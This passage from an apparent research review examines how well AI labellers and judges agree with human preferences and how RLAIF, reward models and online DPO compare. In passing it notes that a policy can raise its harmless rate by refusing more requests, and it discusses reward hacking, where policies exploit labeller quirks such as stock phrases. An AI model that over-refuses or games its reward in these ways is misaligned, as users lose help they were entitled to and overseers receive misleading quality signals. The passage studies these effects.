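Asking for a rationale raised agreement with human preferences by 1.2 to 1.4 points when the prompt used the basic preamble, and by at most 0.6 points when it used the detailed one. Differences of a few tenths of a point may well be noise.

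Worked examples mostly lowered agreement. To check that they had not picked a bad example, the team ran the basic summarisation prompt ten times with a different random example each time. The best run only matched the score without an example. Harmlessness was the exception, where two examples raised agreement by 2.7 points, but examples did not help there when the labeller also had to write a rationale.

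The team also tried sampling 16 rationales for each judgement and averaging the resulting preferences. Agreement fell from 78.0% with a single, most-likely rationale to 76.2% at the lowest sampling temperature and 72.8% at the highest. A higher temperature makes less likely words more common. Using four samples instead of 16 changed the results by no more than 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues suspect that sampling produces worse rationales. In one example about adopted kittens, a rationale sampled at the highest temperature praised a summary for mentioning a diagnosis that appeared only in the other summary.

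On summarisation, the best prompt raised agreement with human preferences by 1.9 points over the basic one. Replacing PaLM 2 S with L added 4.2 points, and replacing XS with L added 15.3. A larger labeller therefore helped more than a better prompt, but a poor prompt could cancel the benefit, since PaLM 2 L with eight examples agreed with people less often than PaLM 2 S did with the best prompt. With the same labeller, agreement also differed by about 4 to 10 points between summarisation and the dialogue tasks. Part of that difference probably comes from the confidence filter, which Lee and colleagues applied only to the summaries.

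### Earlier work on size and length

The link between model size and accuracy was already visible at the start of RLAIF in 2022, when Bai and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on 438 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers wrote and ranked the comparisons themselves. Models got well over 90% of the first 221 right, so the researchers added 217 harder ones. Larger models did better, and writing out their reasoning helped them significantly. From the trend, Bai and colleagues expected models above 52 billion parameters to compete with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

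Averaging five sampled rationales improved their models slightly further, but Lee and colleagues later found the opposite with PaLM 2. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so their results do not settle whether the technique helps in general.

An average agreement rate can also hide a systematic bias, such as a preference for longer answers. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers that a small model had written to three creative prompts. GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer when the difference in length was large. The longer answers may have been better, so this alone does not prove a bias. The team then tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, in which people had already chosen the answer they preferred. Both models agreed with people often when the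 person had preferred the longer answer, and much less often when the person had preferred the shorter one.

To put a number on this, Saito and colleagues subtract the labeller's error rate on pairs where the human chose the longer answer from its error rate on pairs where the human chose the shorter:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{error}\mid \text{human chose shorter}) - P(\text{error}\mid \text{human chose longer}).$$

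The result was 0.428 for GPT-3.5 and 0.328 for GPT-4. A labeller that always picked the longer answer would score 1, but it could still agree fairly often with the human judgements in this dataset, because people also tended to favour longer answers. The measure does not take into account how large the difference in length is.

Both papers tested models that developers have long since replaced, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest. Length still needs checking, because the right length depends on whose choices are the standard. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the favoured answers tended to be wordier in one public preference dataset and less wordy in another.

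### What newer benchmarks count as correct

Many recent studies report a judge's accuracy against labels that did not come from human votes. *JudgeBench* (2024), for example, has 350 pairs of answers, one objectively correct and one wrong, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o, often did only slightly better than guessing on it. A judge can do well on such pairs and still judge the quality of prose poorly.

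*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. Models scored about 20 points lower on it on average. Its categories include factuality, mathematics, safety and precise instruction following. Most of its 1,865 cases have one good answer and three bad ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026), so a judge that guesses would be right on 25% of those cases.

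*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations, the test that comes closest to measuring agreement with ordinary users. It contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. The scoring leaves out ties. In 2024, using the same prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the votes 67.7% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3% and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini 66.5%. A panel of judges reached 68.6%. With a different prompt, GPT-4o scored 67.1% but GPT-4o mini fell to 62.8%, which widened the gap between them from about one point to about four.

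These rates are lower than PaLM 2's 78%, but the pairs are quite different. Each vote here is one user's choice, with no filter for confidence, and both answers usually came from strong models. The top judges' rates may therefore be close together as much because users disagree with one another as because the judges are limited. The benchmark has only one vote per pair, so it cannot be used to separate the two explanations.

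### Where size still helps

Larger judges still do better within at least one recent family of models. Cao and colleagues had 21 judges choose between the answers in 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources, including OpenAI's summary comparisons. Qwen3.5 models matched the reference label on held-out pairs 63.8% of the time at 4 billion parameters, 66.7% at 9 billion and 70.8% at 27 billion. The reference labels mix human choices, AI preferences and benchmark answers, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people.

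*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested a family of compact judges called Kev and found the 0.8-billion-parameter version near chance. Going from 4 to 9 billion parameters added between 0 and 3 points, depending on the test and the form of the question. The 9-billion version scored 69% on JudgeBench, against 70% for the commercial model Claude Haiku 5.5. The flip rate on JudgeBench, which measures how often a judge reverses its verdict, was 38 to 39% at both sizes. The steep fall in position bias that Lee and colleagues saw between PaLM 2 XS and S therefore does not occur in every family.

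Other work on consistency also has mixed results. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), judges trained from Qwen2.5 models became more accurate as their size increased from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and those that write their verdicts also became less sensitive to superficial cues. But *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how much verdicts change when the prompt is reworded, and found no consistent gain from size among Qwen3 judges of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

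A newer model can judge as well as a much larger, older one. To find a judge for training the open model Apertus with online DPO, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compared Qwen3-235B, which needed four machines, with newer models that fit on one. Qwen3.6-27B scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, against 77.5% for Qwen3-235B, and 76.5% on RewardBench 2, against 76.1%. The developers chose the smaller model for both performance and cost.

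The 235-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models nearly tied on RewardBench 2 overall, but each did better in some categories. The larger model scored higher on factuality (80.4% to 77.9%), on safety and on whether an answer keeps to the question. The smaller model made up the difference mainly on cases with several acceptable answers. Total size is also a poor guide to how much computation a model uses to reach a verdict. Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than the smaller model's 27 billion. The weakest of the three judges, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, uses about 3 billion and scored 65.5%.

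Research on moral dilemmas gives a rough idea of how quickly the returns to model size diminish, although it doesn't test choices between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human preferences and found that the distance between them is proportional to $S^{-0.10}$, where $S$ is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size cuts the distance by about 21%, and halving it takes about a thousandfold increase. The fit is loose and explains only half of the variance. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) also found that scale helps unevenly. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model agreed with the human majority on only 50.5% of questions about utilitarianism, while the 27-billion-parameter version did well on them. On questions of justice, even the larger model reached only 73%.

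### Human labels as a substitute for size

A modest number of target labels can improve a judge's results as much as using a larger model. Cao and colleagues asked each judge to compare answers on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and correctness. Without changing the judge itself, they then fitted a weight to each attribute so that the weighted total predicted the reference labels. With 256 labels from each source, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 rose from 66.7% to 70.8%, matching the 27-billion-parameter version without these labels. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 72.9% after fine-tuning on all the training labels.

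Reweighting worked because the judges mostly agreed on how the answers compared on each attribute. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific. Much of their disagreement was about how much each attribute should count, and a more capable model has no obvious way of knowing which weighting a particular group of people would choose. Weighting did not explain all of the disagreement, since agreement fell to 64.2% on factual accuracy. The method also needs a lot of computation, because asking about 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls per pair.

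Across all 21 judges, mean agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Excluding one source, whose labels follow clear differences in style, reduces the average gain from 5.5 points to 4.0.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human judgements of chatbot answers containing advertisements, with ties allowed. A majority vote of eight large models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human verdict only 48 to 50% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on human preferences did better. More judges added little independent information because several of the strongest tended to agree with one another.

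### Reasoning before the verdict

Models trained to reason at length appear to gain much more from reasoning than PaLM 2 gained from a short rationale. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), switching on the thinking mode of small Qwen3 models raised accuracy by 10.5 points. With thinking off, giving the same models seven worked examples raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took 4.5 times as much computation as thinking. Even with thinking on, the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% accuracy on the difficult chat and safety tasks.

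Further reasoning may add little. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared low and medium reasoning effort in ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no effect on accuracy. The judges were given the right answer to a hard exam question and had to decide whether another answer was correct. Average accuracy was already 96.5%, which left little room for improvement. For most items, the study also treated the judges' near-unanimous verdicts as the truth, so it would miss an error that nearly all of them shared. The result is weak evidence on whether longer reasoning helps a judge predict which of two essays a person will like.

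The same researchers did use human ratings in a separate test on single sentences. The judges' sentiment scores were very close to the human averages. Their toxicity scores were less close, and people also disagreed more about toxicity.

### Agreement by task

Agreement now often depends more on the task than on which large judge is used. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether answers broke specific written rules, and the judge agreed with individual annotators almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Both rates fall when the questions are less specific. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared arguments, and two people agreed only slightly more often than chance. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) asked people and two recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, to compare research ideas, with ties allowed.

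| Task | Person with person | Judge with people | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 88.9% | 86.7% | Individual annotators |
| Quality of arguments (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56.0% | 72.0% | Majority vote |
| Research ideas (*Distill, Debate, Discover*) | 44.0% | 63.7% and 65.0% | Human annotators |

In the two lower rows, judges seem to outperform people, though majority votes explain part of the gap on arguments. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns against this comparison because a majority vote removes much of the noise in individual choices. On research ideas, many disagreements involved ties, and outright contradictions occurred in only about 10% of cases between two people and 7 to 10% between a person and a model. The two models gave identical verdicts 82.0% of the time, far more often than either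 matched the annotators.

A newer or more capable judge does not reliably do better on such tasks. In the drug-discovery study, GPT-5 had the lowest agreement with the human majority on every criterion, though the test had only 30 questions. The other judges included Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judges with panels of three experts on 100 pairs of research plans, and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the experts' overall preference half the time. Agreement was 78 to 84% on whether a plan addressed its requirements, but only 50 to 66% on whether its execution was clear.

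The gap between human and AI preferences was widest for fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people and a panel of five AI judges compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one by a reasoning model and one by an ordinary model. The people preferred the reasoning model's story 58.0% of the time, and the panel preferred it 98.3% of the time. Three of the five judges used the same underlying model, but all five favoured the reasoning model's stories. A judge that always chose the reasoning model's story would match 58% of the human choices, which is better than chance, without distinguishing good stories from bad ones.

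## Training runs rated by people

Lee and colleagues went beyond agreement tests by training PaLM 2 XS policies on AI labels and asking people to compare the policies' outputs. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For summaries, the baseline from which training started was PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned on Reddit posts and their summaries. For dialogue, it was a general instruction-tuned version of the same model.

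Raters saw a prompt with answers from several policies and ranked the answers from best to worst, without ties. The team used these rankings to calculate a win rate for each pair of policies. Three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of answers, which contained about 6,000 answers in total. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when all rankings are identical, was between 0.6 and 0.7 across the rating sessions. In harmless dialogue, many answers were equally safe, so raters marked each one as harmless or harmful instead of ranking them.

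### AI labels against human labels

In the main experiment, both methods used a reward model, and PaLM 2 L supplied the AI labels. The table gives the win rates before and after a correction for length.

| Comparison | Task | Win rate | After length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over baseline | Summaries | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF over baseline | Summaries | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | Summaries | 50% | 47% |
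| RLAIF over baseline | Helpful dialogue | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over baseline | Helpful dialogue | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | Helpful dialogue | 52% | 50% |

None of the uncorrected differences between RLAIF and RLHF is statistically significant. Raters preferred RLAIF summaries to the human-written reference summaries 79% of the time, and RLHF summaries 80% of the time.

AI labels did better than human labels on harmless dialogue. Raters marked 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers as harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline, and RLAIF's lead over both was significant. But the raters judged only harm, and a policy can raise its harmless rate by refusing more requests, so these figures do not show whether the RLAIF policy was the better assistant.

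Reward models fitted to human labels matched held-out human choices more often than those fitted to AI labels on all three tasks. The accuracies were 79.3% against 74.2% on summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% on helpfulness, and 72.1% against 69.7% on harmlessness. Some advantage is expected, because the held-out choices came from the same source as the human training labels. But the eight-point lead on helpfulness brought no visible gain in the policy, and on harmlessness the less accurate reward model produced the safer policy.

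Lee and colleagues also read the summaries themselves and found that the two policies often produced similar ones. The RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the poster's age. The RLAIF policy wrote more run-on sentences and ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the poster had not asked that. The team then had people rank 70 pairs blind for accuracy, coverage and coherence, but the policies' scores did not differ significantly.

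Mixing human and AI labels did not help either. A policy whose reward model learned from both beat the baseline 71% of the time, while a policy trained on human labels alone beat it 74% of the time in the same test. Raters had no clear preference between the two policies.

There are two reasons for caution about the finding that RLAIF matched RLHF. First, a language model helped select the checkpoints for both methods, which may have brought their results closer together. Second, Lee and colleagues tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but left it out of the main results. Neither method meaningfully improved on the baseline there after they corrected for length, so the equal performance in the table comes from tasks on which both methods worked.

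### How much of the gain is length

RLHF lengthened the summaries almost as much as RLAIF did, to an average of 161 characters against 164, and raters may favour a longer summary whether or not it is better. Lee and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with a logistic regression. For policies A and B with answers of length $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, they fitted a model of the form

$$P(\text{rater prefers A}) = \sigma\!\left(a + b\,\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

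to the ratings and then set the length ratio to 1. The corrected win rate is $\sigma(a+b)$, the model's prediction for two answers of equal length.

On summaries, the correction removes more than half of each method's lead over an even split. RLAIF's lead falls from 21 points to 9, and RLHF's from 23 to 11. On helpful dialogue, the win rates fall by only 2 or 3 points. On harmless dialogue, where the team used the baseline's average length as the reference, the rates rise slightly, to 91% for RLAIF and 78% for RLHF.

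Neither column in the table gives the true gain. A summary that includes more of the important facts will usually be longer, and the regression counts that benefit as an effect of length. It also assumes that one smooth curve describes how raters respond to length. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect and suggest training all the policies to write at similar lengths instead. The corrected figures are probably best read as cautious estimates.

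### Direct scoring against a reward model

The labeller for direct RLAIF was PaLM 2 XS. Any difference between this run and the main RLAIF policy could have come from either the method or the size of the labeller, so Lee and colleagues also trained a policy using a reward model trained on labels from XS. They call this same-size RLAIF, because the labeller is the same size as the policy. The results on summaries were as follows.

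| Comparison | Win rate | After length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same-size reward-model RLAIF over baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Direct RLAIF over baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Direct RLAIF over same-size reward-model RLAIF | 60% | 56% |

Before the correction, direct RLAIF's advantage is significant both against the baseline and head to head. Lee and colleagues do not report tests for the corrected figures, but these are consistent with each other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 65% and 59% against a common opponent imply a head-to-head rate of about 56%, the rate they found.

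This is good evidence that the direct policy was better, but the reason is less clear. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the absence of a reward model, which can distort the labeller's preferences and become outdated. They point out that the two runs differed only in the reward function, but changing it also changed several other things.

One difference between the runs was the question put to the labeller. For the reward model, XS compared two summaries, and its position bias probably left many of the averaged labels close to even, which gives a reward model little to learn from. In the direct run, XS graded one summary at a time, so the order of summaries could not affect its grades. *Direct Advantage Regression* reports that scalar rewards from AI judges matched human preferences more often than AI comparisons did, so part of the direct run's gain may come from grading summaries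 instead of comparing them. If so, a labeller with little position bias, such as PaLM 2 L, would gain less from the switch.

The use of rationales also differed. XS wrote an explanation before each comparison but gave its direct scores without one. Lee and colleagues had measured the benefit of rationales only with L, and a small model's explanations may contain enough mistakes to make its labels worse. The scale of the reward changed too, which changed the strength of the penalty for drift.

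Further runs could have separated these causes. Fitting a reward model to XS's 1-to-10 scores of stored summaries would have kept the grading prompt and removed only XS's direct scoring during training. Refitting the reward model during training would have shown how much staleness mattered. Without such runs, the 60% win rate measures the combined effect of all the changes.

On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 66% of the time. The labeller and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so the model improved by training on its own grades. It could do this because grading an answer is easier than writing one. The summarisation runs are a less strict example of self-improvement, because the policy had extra training on summaries and the labeller did not.

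In their conference slides, Lee and colleagues compare the direct policy's 66% with the 63% that reward-model RLAIF achieved on the same task. The reward-model policy had learned from PaLM 2 L's labels, so the direct run did at least as well with a much smaller labeller. But the gap is small, and the paper gives no head-to-head result or length-corrected rate for the direct policy. The team did not train a same-size reward-model policy on helpfulness, so the comparison changes both the labeller and the method.

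Self-grading does not work on every task. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act for a user without leaking private information, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The untrained judges agreed with people on only 43 to 52% of comparisons, with ties as a third option, and training on their verdicts made the policy worse. Training improved the policy when the judge also saw human annotations of two other answers to the same prompt. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that neither leaked private details nor left out necessary ones rose from 19.1% to 32.6%. A generative reward model trained on human labels raised it to only 26.1%. Other language models, not people, graded the policies' answers, but the results suggest that self-grading needs a task the model can already judge tolerably well.

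Lee and colleagues never used PaLM 2 L to score answers directly, and they did not try direct scoring on harmless dialogue. Their results therefore cannot show whether direct scoring helps as much with a strong labeller as with a weak one, or whether a developer who can afford PaLM 2 L should use it for direct scoring.

### The size of the labeller

In the same summarisation runs, the reward-model RLAIF policy trained on L's labels beat the baseline 71% of the time, and the one trained on XS's labels beat it 68% of the time. The difference has a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. After the length correction, both policies won 59% of the time, even though L had matched human choices 15 percentage points more often than XS on the agreement test.

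Part of this gap disappeared before reinforcement learning began. The reward model fitted to XS's labels matched 66.4% of held-out human preferences, and the one fitted to L's matched 74.2%. Fitting a reward model reduced the difference between the labellers from about 15 points to about 8. The XS reward model seems to have been more accurate than XS itself, which agreed with people 62.7% of the time. The two tests used different pairs, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the labeller had the easier test, because its pairs were limited to those on which the annotator was confident, and Lee and colleagues mention no such filter for the reward models.

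A student model can do better than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are mostly noise. XS's strong position bias would act as noise once the team had averaged its labels over the two orders. The near-even labels on inconsistent pairs don't push the reward model in any particular direction, so it learns mostly from the pairs that XS judged consistently. The reward model also reads one summary at a time, so it cannot learn a preference for the second position. This explanation is plausible, but Lee and colleagues did not test it.

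A second experiment seems to show the opposite, that small differences in agreement matter a great deal. With PaLM 2 L as the labeller, replacing the basic prompt with the detailed one and a rationale raised agreement by only 1.9 points, but raters preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time.

| Change in the labels | Agreement with people | Reward-model accuracy | Win rate over baseline | After length correction |
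|---|---|---|---|---|
| From XS to L | 62.7% to 78.0% | 66.4% to 74.2% | 68% to 71% | 59% to 59% |
| From basic to detailed prompt | 76.1% to 78.0% | 77.9% to 74.2% | 63% to 67% | 59% to 63% |

Much of the contrast comes from comparing two kinds of win rate. The 59% is a head-to-head result, while the 71% and 68% are win rates against the baseline. The paper gives no head-to-head result between L and XS. Against the baseline, the better prompt added 4 points and the larger labeller added 3. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, these differences would correspond to head-to-head rates of about 54% and 53%. The prompt's measured rate of 59% is higher, but it falls to 55% after the length correction.

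The two effects are similar in size, although one change to the labels raised agreement eight times as much as the other. Reward-model accuracy does not explain this either, because it rose with the larger labeller but fell with the better prompt.

Chance could also produce differences of this size. Lee and colleagues report one policy for each condition, and two training runs with identical settings can produce somewhat different policies. Their results give a rough idea of the variation. The policy from the detailed prompt used the same recipe as the RLAIF policy in the main experiment, but its win rate over the baseline was 67% in one test and 71% in the other. After the length correction, these rates became 63% and 59%. The corrected win rate of RLHF over the baseline also differed between two tests, at 61% and 67%. These differences are as large as the effects of labeller size and of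 the prompt.

The significance tests cover only part of this uncertainty. The rounded win rates and a p-value of 0.07 imply very roughly 1,500 ratings in each comparison. Because three people rated every set of answers, those ratings would come from only about 500 posts. A test that treated the ratings as independent would overstate its precision, and no test on them can measure how much the policies would change if the team retrained them. By the same calculation, the 66% and 63% on helpful dialogue would not differ significantly.

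Lee and colleagues expected more accurate labels to give better policies, and they cautiously interpreted the prompt experiment as support for this. The XS and L runs weaken the case. Together, the runs do not rule out a benefit from a larger labeller, but they show that developers cannot infer the size of that benefit from an agreement rate, at least when a reward model is trained on the labels and used to train the policy.

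### Online feedback from a large labeller

In the second human-rated study, Guo and colleagues tested an online version of DPO in which a labeller chooses between two fresh answers at each step. They used the same three tasks and PaLM 2 XS policies as Lee and colleagues, and adopted their detailed labelling prompt without the rationale. PaLM 2 L was the labeller in most runs. The study therefore covers a strong labeller with no reward model, though the labeller compares answers instead of scoring them.

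Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 and picked the best one. Guo and colleagues first compared online DPO with offline DPO, which learned from the human choices already in each dataset.

| Task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
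| Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

On summaries, the researchers repeated the comparison with two other loss functions for preference pairs, IPO and SLiC. Raters chose the online version 64.8% of the time with IPO and 71.4% with SLiC. The researchers do not report how many prompts the raters saw, but the percentages for DPO on summaries match 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses out of 91, which suggests a small sample. With so few losses, there is little doubt about which version raters preferred, but the exact size of the preference is uncertain.

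The online policy learned from its own current answers and PaLM 2 L's choices, while the offline policy learned from other models' answers and people's choices. Guo and colleagues attribute the gain to fresh answers and fresh feedback. Their training curves partly support this, because the offline policy's win rate, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro, fell sharply after about 3,500 steps while the online policy's kept rising. A run with human choices on fresh answers would have shown whether the gain came from the fresh answers or the change of labeller, but it would have cost far too much.

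They then compared online DPO with RLHF and with RLAIF in a four-way test on summaries, following Lee and colleagues' training procedure for both. PaLM 2 L provided the feedback for RLAIF as well. Raters picked online DPO's summary 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%, and called the remaining 26% ties. (The paper's introduction lists the fine-tuned baseline as one of the four policies, but the plotted results show offline DPO in its place.)

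Online DPO also wrote longer summaries. To check whether this explained its lead, Guo and colleagues sorted each policy's summaries into six groups by length and compared the average scores. Online DPO scored higher than the others at similar lengths. In a separate experiment on helpful dialogue, the researchers told the labeller to prefer short or very short answers. The average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90 and 40 respectively, and the human score fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26. Even the shortest answers scored slightly above the baseline's 3.19. The extra length evidently helped somewhat, though it was not the only source of improvement.

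#### Removing the reward model

Online DPO differs from RLAIF in its training algorithm and in the source of its feedback. Guo and colleagues separated the two by training another online DPO policy, using the reward model from the RLAIF run to choose between the answers. This policy beat RLAIF, so the algorithm alone accounts for some of the gain. But it won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy that had learned directly from PaLM 2 L. Those two runs used the same algorithm and the same kind of pairwise choice, and their feedback came originally from the same labeller.

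This is a cleaner test of removing the reward model than Lee and colleagues' comparison, and its result is in the same direction. Its weakness is that the judge was Gemini Pro, which agreed with human choices on 69 to 72% of pairs, depending on the task. When Gemini Pro and people both compared online with offline DPO on summaries, their results were similar. Gemini Pro chose the online policy 82% of the time. The human figure was 78%, counting each tie as half a win. The test also doesn't show whether the reward model did badly because it was small, because it had learned imperfectly from L, or because it had gone stale.

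The advantage also depends on having a good labeller. *TS-Align* (2024) found that online feedback from gpt-3.5-turbo worked less well than iterative DPO with a fixed reward model. This was true for both a 13-billion-parameter reward model and a much smaller one based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Both iterative methods also labelled answers from the current policy, so the online feedback had no fresher answers to make up for its weak labeller.

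#### Smaller labellers online

Guo and colleagues repeated online DPO on summaries with each of the three sizes of PaLM 2 as the labeller. Gemini Pro compared the resulting policies with the earlier ones.

| Labeller | Against baseline | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
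| PaLM 2 L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

The size of the labeller matters a great deal here. Going from XS to S raised the win rate against offline DPO by 11 points, and going from S to L raised it by another 35. On Lee and colleagues' agreement test, the first step gave the larger gain, with 11 points between XS and S and only 4 between S and L. The two studies used slightly different prompts, but a few points of agreement between the two larger labellers can clearly go with a large difference in the policy.

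There are few human ratings of these runs. People gave the policy trained with XS an average score of 3.41, against 3.38 for RLHF and 3.46 for offline DPO. The policy trained with L had scored 3.95 in the earlier test, in which offline DPO also scored 3.46. If the two sets of scores are comparable, people too rated the policy trained with the larger labeller considerably higher. They rated the XS policy only slightly below offline DPO, whereas Gemini Pro preferred offline DPO to it by nearly two to one.

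A larger labeller seems to have helped far more in online DPO than in Lee and colleagues' reward-model runs. One reason may be that their reward model learned from soft labels and could average out errors over 92,000 pairs, whereas online DPO ignores how strong each preference is. The pairs in online DPO are also harder to judge because both answers come from the same policy. In OpenAI's summarisation data, even the researchers agreed with one another less often on such pairs.

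The results for XS conflict more directly. In Lee and colleagues' study, a policy trained directly on XS's scores for single answers beat the baseline 74% of the time, at least as often as the policy trained on L's labels through a reward model. In Guo and colleagues' study, a policy trained directly on XS's online comparisons of pairs won only 41.3% of the time against reward-model RLAIF with L's labels. XS has severe position bias when it compares pairs, which may explain the conflict, but the studies also used different training algorithms, and people judged the outcome in the first while Gemini Pro judged it in the second.

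A labeller can be useful even when it is smaller than the policy. Guo and colleagues trained a PaLM 2 S policy on helpful dialogue with the smaller PaLM 2 XS as the labeller. In comparisons judged by Gemini Pro, the policy beat its baseline 77.4% of the time and offline DPO 59.4% of the time. With PaLM 2 L as the labeller, the figures were 92.2% and 89.3%. All their other policies were PaLM 2 XS, and they note that better answers are harder to tell apart, so the results may not carry over to larger policies.

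### Human ratings since 2024

A limited search of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which people compared policies trained by direct scoring with policies trained through a reward model, or compared policies trained with labellers of different sizes. Such studies may exist, particularly inside companies. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues still cites Lee and colleagues for how close AI feedback can come to human feedback. The human-rated evidence therefore comes mainly from two Google studies of one model family, and developers have long since replaced all the models involved.

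Researchers still collect human ratings of trained policies, but the recent examples answer narrower questions. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a small group of non-experts made blind comparisons between a trained policy and its starting point. The majority preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the starting policy in 8.7%. Four model judges picked a winner more often and chose the trained policy in 56.7 to 62.0% of cases. The comparison shows that training helped, but not whether another source of feedback would have done better.

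*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) checked a model judge, GPT-5-nano, against people. Two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers and put the policy's win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. Each of them agreed with GPT-5-nano on only about 75% of individual pairs. Many of the disagreements must have cancelled out, so a judge's estimate of the overall win rate can be more accurate than its agreement on single pairs suggests. Cancellation is less likely if the judge shares a bias with the labeller that trained the policy, and a check on 200 examples from one kind of training run cannot rule out a shared bias.

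The nearest recent equivalent of the XS and L comparison is in *RLTHF* (2025), which used a model judge from the start. It trained DPO policies on labels from GPT-4o, from the smaller GPT-4o mini and from people, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each policy with the fine-tuned baseline. On Reddit summaries, the win rates were 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels, 56.4% with GPT-4o mini's and 60.2% with human labels. The gap of about 3 points between the two model labellers is similar to the one between PaLM 2 L and XS. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4o's labels gave a win rate of 49.2%, no better than the baseline, while human labels gave 55.7%.

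## Training runs rated by other models and benchmarks

*RLTHF* used a third model to rate policies trained on labels from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Many studies do the same, because a model can rate far more answers than people can. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), for example, tested six trained versions of the same policy on five benchmarks, and one DPO run took about three hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Such studies cover many labellers and training signals that the human-rated studies left out.

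An evaluator model may share the labeller's biases, which would inflate the measured improvement. Suppose a labeller's score is the sum of an answer's real quality and a bonus for something people don't value, such as stock phrases. If training raises the quality by 0.2 points and the bonus by 0.3, people would see an improvement of 0.2. The measured improvement would be 0.5 if the labeller were also the evaluator, and 0.35 if the evaluator were a different model that gave half the bonus.

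Preferences shared by the labeller and the judge can also distort comparisons between training methods. A policy that follows its labeller more closely picks up more of both the labeller's good judgement and its quirks. If direct scoring passes on the labeller's preferences more faithfully than a reward model does, it could win a test graded by the labeller even if people saw no difference. Answer keys and automatic checks avoid this problem, but they measure only part of what makes an answer good.

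### Labellers from 125 million parameters to GPT-4

*Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) compared four labellers on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons: three open models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4. The policy was OPT-1.3B, an open model from 2022, and a separate reward model based on Mistral 7B scored its answers. The three open labellers produced policies with nearly the same score, and the smallest sometimes did better than GPT-4.

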